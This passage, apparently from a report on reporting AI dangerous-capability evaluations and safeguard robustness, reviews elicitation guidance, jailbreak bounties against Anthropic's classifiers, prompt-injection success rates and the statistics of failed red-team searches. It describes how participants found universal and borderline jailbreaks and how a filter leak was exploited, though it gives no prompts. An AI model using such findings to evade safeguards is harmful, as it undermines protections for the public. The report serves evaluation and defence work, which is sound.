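The testers' access to the model matters as much as their time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At AL1, testers can query the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but learn very little about how the company built it. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial background information. AL3 gives testers everything, including the ability to fine-tune. Readers can tell from the level which explanations for a failure the testers could check. Written reasoning, for example, can help testers distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. Heron 2's testers had AL1 access with the reasoning visible.

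Suppose that in six of the runs Heron 2 stopped halfway and asked a user for permission to go on, although no user was there. The scoring rule counts these runs as failures, but anyone who wanted to use the model for a real attack would fix the problem in minutes. METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could remove them. Spurious failures, such as refusals, formatting errors and giving up early, have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs, such as an agent checking every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, are easy to fix on one task, but the fix might hurt the model on another.

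METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures, even those that first appear in the final test, by either rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures, provided the testers made a genuine effort to fix them on practice tasks. Evaluators may treat tradeoffs either way. METR also wants evaluators to describe why each failed run failed and to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later check that statement by trying to find one. METR presents these failure categories as informed guesses and had not carried out a full evaluation with them when it published the guidelines. The categories still help readers tell whether 100 failed runs had one trivial cause or many serious ones, which a failure rate alone can't show.

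The last condition is the attacker whom the test represents. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 between them. AISI relates its elicitation experiments to different kinds of malicious user, who vary in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. The complete claim about Heron 2 could read:

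> We tested the Heron 2 model we released on 3 March and a copy we had trained not to refuse. Neither took control of the main server in any of five simulated office networks. We did 20 runs per network, each of up to 50 million tokens, and an automatic check decided whether a run had succeeded. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and a scaffold for keeping notes, with prompts we developed on 15 other networks. We gave it no extra training in hacking. Two professional penetration testers each spent 60 hours on elicitation. They could read the model's reasoning but not inspect its internals. In six runs the model stopped to ask for permission, so we changed the prompt and repeated those runs. The test represents a criminal group with paid access and moderate hacking skills. It does not cover anyone who has the weights or can fine-tune the model.

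The eight-word statement is now a paragraph, but the testers already knew everything that was added. A reader who thinks 50 million tokens is too few can ask for a longer run, and one who worries about a foreign intelligence service can see that the claim does not cover that threat.

### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

The paragraph about Heron 2 reports the result but not how much it matters. Failing to break into a poorly defended network is much stronger evidence of weakness than failing to break into a well-defended one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask companies to state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, which would "rule out" one, and whether they chose these thresholds before running the test. In their example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test about problems that come up in laboratory work. Answering such questions is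 probably much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a score above 60% is only slight evidence that it has it. Many tests can support a conclusion in only one direction, and readers can't tell which one from the score.

Each threshold applies to a single test, but companies usually base their conclusions on several. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also ask for "falsification conditions", the results that would have changed the overall conclusion. In their example, a company lists five warning signs, such as the model beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks, and commits to raising the model's risk level if three of the five appear. It gives this list to the British and American government institutes before testing begins. For full credit, a real company must say whether it made such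 a commitment publicly or to a credible third party.

Committing early helps because people tend to find reasons to accept a result they want. A company that planned to release Heron 2 on Monday and saw it take over one network on Friday might decide over the weekend that the network had been unrealistically easy. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure to address this problem, with six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the team submits its plan to a public archive that records the date. The team may still change the plan, for example if a pilot run exposes a fault, but its final report must describe and explain every departure. The International Network also regards pre-registration as best practice, and describes teams that approve even a draft of the report before they start work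 with the model.

Setting a threshold in advance does not make up for weak elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 on Meta's buffer overflow tasks would have fallen below almost any "rule out" threshold. Even if Meta had registered that threshold months ahead, the conclusion would have been overturned when Project Zero gave the model a debugger. A low score on an easy test rules out a capability only if the testers also show that they made an adequate effort to elicit it.

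McCaslin and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for forecasts. Every company should estimate how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation over the following three to six months. A company that plans to release the weights should add an estimate for the following 12 to 24 months. Companies should also state how long their staff had to study the results before release, since a team that receives them the night before can hardly interpret them well.

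### What the proposals cover

Several other documents overlap with STREAM and PREP-Eval but have different purposes and readers. METR wrote its guidelines for evaluators who want a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without making every improvement themselves. AISI's protocol began as a checklist to make its own teams' experiments comparable. It covers finding and fixing gross failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still developing.

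The US standards agency NIST covers automated benchmarks in NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network's July guide still refers readers to that draft. NIST intends the practices to be voluntary. According to the International Network, NIST calls capability elicitation "performance optimisation." The Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and covers elicitation for outside evaluators in more depth.

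That guide does not cover red-teaming or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents, including scaffold design. An evaluator could follow all of its advice on prompts, settings and records and still publish the sentence "The model cannot carry out a network intrusion." The guide does ask evaluators to define beforehand exactly what they are measuring, and it notes that this limits the claims they can make from the results. But it does not cover the step from a result to a claim about danger, where many of the problems arise.

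Evaluators often have to choose between treating all models alike and getting the best out of each one. The International Network recommends always scoring every model the same way. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. ARC Prize faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra and published scores from both approaches.

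Unlike the other documents, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice places duties on the companies that sign it. According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires them to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that the result reflects the thing under test and not a fault in the procedure, while external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Both depend partly on elicitation. A test lacks internal validity if the model fails only because its scaffold cut off the instructions, and it lacks external validity if real attackers have better tools than the testers did.

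The Code also requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they suggest that AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to these three standards. On that reading, a company could meet the lowest standard while showing evaluators only the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk.

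Alongside its audit, *Frontier Lag* introduces VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers. The fields it adds to existing medical and scientific checklists include the model snapshot, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompts and sampling settings. The three core items, which apply to nearly every paper, are the exact model version, the scope of the capability claim, and whether reasoning was on. *Frontier Lag* estimates that reporting these three would take about 500 characters, or two sentences.

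| Proposal | Main users | Contribution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers reporting chemical and biological benchmarks | Detailed elicitation, thresholds, falsification conditions | Does not judge the quality of the test |
| METR's guidelines | Evaluators of autonomous agents | Sorting failures by how fixable they are | METR had not tried the full method |
| AISI's protocol | AISI's own researchers | Consistent experiments, shared null results | Partly a matter of craft |
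| NIST AI 800-2 | Anyone running automated benchmarks | Common practices for valid, reproducible tests | Voluntary draft |
| International Network guide | Outside evaluators | Settings to record, separate tuning and test data | Omits interpretation and red-teaming |
| PREP-Eval | Mainly small and medium-sized teams | A dated plan and explained departures from it | Covers evaluations in general, with no particular focus on elicitation |
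| VERSIO-AI | Academic authors | A short core that fits in two sentences | Still open to revision |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Companies that sign the Code | Duties in place of advice | "Appropriate" access is undefined |

The proposals are mostly compatible, and a large developer could follow nearly all of them, but a small evaluator could not. The International Network treats the question of what a small evaluator should do first as unresolved. The Heron 2 example suggests that a team short of money could start by recording the version, safeguards, tools, number of runs and token limit, and state which comparisons it didn't make. Recording these details adds almost nothing to the cost of an evaluation, whereas comparing several set-ups can multiply it.

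### How published work measures up

*Frontier Lag* gives the broadest picture of academic practice. It searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. It then used a language model to select those that tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result, which left 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The same language model read each abstract and recorded which AI system the paper tested and how widely the paper generalized. Two people independently coded a sample, and the study used the 231 papers with agreed codes to correct the model's errors.

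They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts made clear whether the reasoning was on. That is perhaps unsurprising given how short abstracts are, but only 21.2% of the full texts (111 of 524) made it clear. Omitting this can badly mislead readers, as Astra's scores at different reasoning settings showed.

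In the full texts, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy where it applied, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models capable of using tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. That share was 0.6% for 2023 papers and 3.0% for 2026 papers.

In the audit, the researchers could obtain full texts for only about a quarter of the papers, and medicine and education were over-represented among those. They did not rerun any experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. They found no clear difference in how outdated the tested models were between papers with negative findings and those with positive ones, so poor reporting seems to be common across this literature rather than peculiar to sceptics of AI.

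Developers know far more about their models than most academics do, but they don't always explain their conclusions better. Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. His main complaint is that the companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though they were close. Yet o3 did well on all four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing any of them to human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

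Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies' elicitation was often poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he accepts that there may have been a good reason for the discrepancy and objects mainly that Anthropic didn't give one.

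Stein-Perlman describes his elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore can't establish how common the problem is. No commenter on his post identified themselves as replying for a company, but one defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning and so exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice. That may well be right, and it is the kind of reasoning Stein-Perlman wants the companies to publish so that readers can check it. He thinks it would be easy for them to explain their interpretations and what would change their minds, and that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

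STREAM turns most of these complaints into criteria that an outsider can score, giving a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a late draft, then used the feedback to clarify the criteria. They warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. A company could score highly by giving a full and honest account of a dangerous model.

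### Details that companies want to withhold

One objection to this openness is that it could help people who want to cause harm. A list of the jailbreaks that got past a filter would be useful to anyone hoping to do the same, and a sample question about modifying a virus might teach a reader something dangerous. Companies also don't want rivals to copy their best scaffolds and training methods, which took time and money to develop.

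McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The third party then provides a statement about what it has seen, which the company includes in the report. A company that does this loses no marks for the omission. Smaller measures can also help, such as blacking out the name of a virus in a sample question, which still lets readers see how difficult the question is.

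Sharing secrets with outside evaluators carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with access to a model's word probabilities might work out parts of its design, and that those who work for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They think developers can probably control these risks with methods other industries already use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. These measures take staff time, and some developers may have nobody experienced in setting them up.

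Attestation (a third party's signed statement) is a reasonable answer for details that really are dangerous to publish, but "An independent institute confirmed that our elicitation was rigorous" is another unconditional claim. To be useful, the statement would have to specify what the institute saw, how long it had, and whether it tried to improve on the company's results. Fewer details are dangerous than companies might suggest. Nothing in the paragraph about Heron 2 would help an attacker. The exact prompts might, but the paragraph leaves them out. The number of runs, the token limit, the testers' hours and the state of the safeguards are rarely sensitive, and a reader can learn a great deal from them.

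A third party with enough access can also check whether the company's account is accurate. Stated conditions can be false. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found that cyber evaluations that were supposed to be isolated had reached the systems of three real organisations.

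## Stating robustness against a specified attacker and amount of testing

A robustness claim has to start with the attacker, because a safeguard can only be robust against particular attackers. A capability report can describe the attacker last, as the paragraph about Heron 2 did. Besides the goal, skill, access, time and money in the attacker model, a reader needs to know how much the testers knew about the safeguard and how many attempts they made.

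The claim must also define what counts as a break. If a model is guarding a password, a single leak counts. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so a developer may worry less about a single leaked answer than about a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. A filter that leaks one answer a week fails a test for single leaks but may pass a test for universal jailbreaks.

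### The first bounty

Anthropic has published unusually full details of how it tested one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Both are language models trained on artificial examples, which another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution").

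The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested it with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000" hours.

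Participants knew how the system was built. They had to find one method that got detailed answers to ten set questions. Each report paid up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the method got answered. An answer passed if its score on a checklist of relevant details was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more.

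None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, though nine got more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report got more than five, and no one got more than six across all their reports.

These results depend on how the bounty defined success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions, but the bounty required success on all ten, so a method that worked on nine would fit the definition and still fail. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by this requirement because he thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

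Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. They illustrate this with a calculation in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If partial answers were useless, the chance of getting through N steps would be 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, although in the bounty over 30 reports were successful on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Someone who gets seven answers might also find the other three in a library. Requiring all ten answers suits a claim about novices who depend on the AI model throughout, while Willison's criterion suits a claim about a chemist stuck on a single step.

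The claim also applies more to the filters than to the product. One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably excluded it from a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any component. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Any filter becomes robust if it refuses enough, so a robustness claim needs to include the refusal rate.

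### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system withstood attacks for five days, but four participants got past all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one, which needed parts of an answer as input and substantial changes between questions.

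| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry | Automatic grading throughout |
| Largest prize | $15,000 per report | $20,000 |
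| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The two tests used different filters, so the demonstration doesn't show that the first result was wrong. By then Anthropic had developed an updated version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration seems to have used something close to it. A filter that blocks less may be easier to beat. The subject, the number of questions and the feedback also changed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show which difference mattered most.

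Anthropic says that two features made the demonstration easier to beat than a real product. Participants learned immediately from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader refused to grade about 10% of submissions on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

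Even the term "participant" needs a definition. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, and Anthropic also gives 339 as the total number of participants, so the total seems to exclude people who tried but failed the first question.

### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

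| System | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.71 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.85 |
| Two-stage filter, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.78 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.05 |

The production system has the lowest rate and refused just 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its robustness did not come from mass refusals. But the counts are tiny. At the second system's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce at most one high-risk attack almost half the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage filter, so the test conditions were not exactly the same across rows.

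The two-stage filter shows most clearly why a claim must name the attacker. In the bounty, no single attack got all eight questions answered in enough detail. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A report can therefore say that no participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but it would be false to say that the system has none.

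Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues used the same bounty method here, so we can't tell from the result how the system would fare against the experts who beat its predecessor. They acknowledge that attackers have often broken published defences by adapting to them.

Robustness also depends on who is allowed to bypass the filter. In a report on its deployed safeguards, Anthropic says that some users it has vetted by hand can use models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. The bounty results don't cover an attacker who gains control of one of those accounts. Part of the report's evidence comes from red-teaming earlier versions of the classifiers, although Anthropic also tested release candidates.

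### What an hour of red-teaming measures

Anthropic's thousands of hours are a total across many people, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that the experts found one in every system they tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

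That increase compares the times for two different tasks. The expert attacking the earlier system found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time originally spent discovering the weakness. AISI also doesn't name the two systems, so the figures can't show that one company's safeguards improved 40-fold.

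Other results from AISI vary about as widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports a time to break of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Between providers, the time for recent models ranged from around 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies explains that a model can look very robust in its system card and then embarrass its developer on social media, because the card covers the requests the company worked hardest to block. Evaluators should therefore report the type of request with a time to break. They should also report the type of access, since open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break.

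The 4,720-hour total is easier to reconcile with the seven-hour figure once it is divided among the first bounty's 183 active participants, who averaged about 26 hours each. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the high-risk attacks on the two-stage filter took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only universal attack on the single-filter system took 100. If the prototype had a weakness that took a skilled person 40 hours to find, many participants could have stopped before finding it, regardless of the total hours spent.

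Total hours don't fully describe how much testing was done. Ten experts working for 100 hours each and 1,000 amateurs working for one hour each both put in 1,000 hours. The experts have time to study the filter, learn from their failures and build tools. The amateurs mostly repeat the obvious first attempts, but among so many people, someone may try an odd idea that ten people with similar training would never consider. Readers can't tell these tests apart from the total alone, so a report also needs to give at least the number of people, their experience and how the hours were spread among them. How much confidence a given number of hours without a successful attack should provide is a separate, statistical question.

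The hours are also estimates. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counted every block in which a participant was active. They calibrated the result against hours that participants reported in a survey, which paid $50 per response regardless of the answer, and they warn that the self-reports may make the total too high. On the other hand, the logs don't record time spent thinking about the filter without sending it messages.

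Hours are an even weaker measure of effort when attacks are automated. A program can run unattended overnight, and renting ten times as many computers allows ten times as many attempts in the same hour. For an automated attacker, a report should state the number of attempts, the tokens used or the dollars spent. It should also define an attempt, which could be one message or a long conversation. The production system received about 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so participants were probably not writing each one from scratch.

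Payment affects how hard people try. The first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, most of it dependent on results. Participants earned their reward once an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

### Success by number of attempts

A system card can avoid some of these problems by reporting the success rate after one attempt and again after several. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. These figures, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, come from a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*:

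| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

An attacker with a single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 about 1 time in 500, and one with 15 attempts succeeds about 1 time in 50. A company could make the model look more robust by reporting only the first figure. Mythos 5 does slightly worse, but the difference might be due to chance. Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, is between two and three times as easy to attack as Opus 5, whether the attacker gets one attempt or 15. Sonnet 5 is close to Opus 4.8.

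Muse Spark was the most robust model from another company, but an attacker with 15 attempts was eight times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5. The same attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, and Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Comparing Sol's 20.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts with Opus 5's 0.2% after one would misleadingly suggest a 100-fold difference. The table stops at 15 attempts, and an attacker who controls a busy website may get many more.

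Results for an older model suggest how much those further attempts can matter. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate for strong attacks is 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the formula from the previous section would give 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100. The true curve is flatter because some targets fall easily and others almost never do. If target i falls with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the average success rate after k attempts is

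average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

which is never higher than the figure for targets that all share the average probability. The calculation leaves out attackers who learn from each failure, and they could push the rate back up. A developer therefore can't work out the risk at 100 attempts from the result for one, and has to measure it.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with safeguards on. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. The attacker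 in the Opus 4.8 test was an automated tool that adapts to the model, so the rise from zero to 7.03% doesn't show that the newer model is weaker unless Opus 4.6 faced the same attacker.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The result is impressive for those scenarios, but the same model's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is a reason to say only that it "may" have solved the problem.

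### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To meet the first condition, a study needs a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the resources and other limits on the attack.

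One of their examples is a published paper that compared two jailbreak methods, which scored 0.89 and 0.31, and concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method got 392 attempts at each harmful request and was counted as successful if the most promising answer complied, while the second got one attempt. Even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. The higher score might therefore reflect a better method or just the additional attempts.

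Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and tried each one 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88% on the same model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges of harmfulness, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should clearly beat repetition before anyone calls it effective.

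Some of those 160 requests were barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests reflects a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions as much as any weakness in its safeguards.

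The judge, usually another language model, can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system but counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, it will report 46%. The second system will look much safer even though the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want studies to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

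Readers can easily mismatch attack success rates, even within one paper. In the Constitutional Classifiers paper, Sharma and colleagues report that attacks on Claude without the new filters succeeded about 14% of the time on one test set and 86% on another. The first set sampled queries from the bounty. Participants had altered many of these so much to get past the filters that they rarely produced harmful answers even from an unguarded model. The second set contained artificial jailbreaks that the researchers had selected because they worked on an unguarded model. The grading rules and the version of Claude also differed. With filters, the rates fell to 0.5% and 4.4%, so attacks became roughly 20 to 30 times less likely to succeed. Comparing the 14% from the first set with the 4.4% from the second would wrongly suggest that the filters cut successful attacks by only two-thirds.

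### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Other parts of computer security have a formal way to describe the attacker. The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, and their manual for evaluators is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022). Evaluators score an attack by its "attack potential", roughly the resources needed to succeed. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the method to one type of secure system, lists five factors: elapsed time, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment.

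Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, give these ranges of points for the first four:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

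Evaluators add up the points and convert the total to a level. According to *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems*, up to 9 points is "basic", 10–13 "enhanced-basic", 14–19 "moderate", 20–24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". If a team of experts breaks a filter in under a week with public information, unlimited access and ordinary computers, none of which add points, the attack scores 9, which is only basic. If the team also needed critical secrets about the filter, the attack would score 20, which is high.

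The five factors apply fairly well to AI models, and so does the distinction between finding an attack and carrying it out, which comes from the smartcard version of the scheme. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the two separately, then adds the scores. An attack that took months to find may take minutes to repeat once someone publishes a script. Separate scores would have shown why AISI's experts needed only 10 minutes for the earlier of its two systems.

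The point values carry over less well. AISI's 40-fold increase, from ten minutes to seven hours, would not change the score for time, because both are under a week. None of the factors directly measures the number of attempts, which made a tenfold difference to the result for Opus 5. EURO-MILS describes the general method as independent of technology and notes that other fields have written their own refinements, so AI evaluators could write theirs.

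They would also have to allow for frequent changes to the product. GlobalPlatform points out that smartcards are often hard to update, whereas connected devices regularly receive patches. A company that hosts an AI model can change its filters at any time, which may fix a known weakness or introduce a new one. A rating would therefore apply only to the version the evaluators tested.

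## How much evidence a failed search provides

A failed search is strong evidence that a problem is absent only if the search would probably have found the problem had it existed. For simple tests, we can calculate that probability. Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests and it refuses every one. A model that answers one such request in 1,000 would still refuse all 520 about 59% of the time.

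### Zero successes in n trials

Let p be the probability that a single trial finds the failure. If the trials are independent and p is the same in each, the probability of finding nothing in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

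The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, and advises using it for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and the two get closer as n grows.

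The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. Suppose model A refuses all of 100 requests and model B refuses all of 1,000. Their bounds are about 3% and 0.3%, and a buyer who mistakes these for estimates will think A is ten times as dangerous, although neither model has failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends stating openly what one believed before the test and carrying the full range of uncertainty into those predictions and decisions.

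### Hours without a break

The same reasoning applies to time. If attackers break a safeguard at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no break in t hours is e^(−λt), so t hours without a break give a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/t. Anthropic's first bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, which gives a bound of about one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours of attacks, equivalent to 2,500 people working a 40-hour week, would yield about 100 breaks. Using Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours for the bounty lowers that number to about 63.

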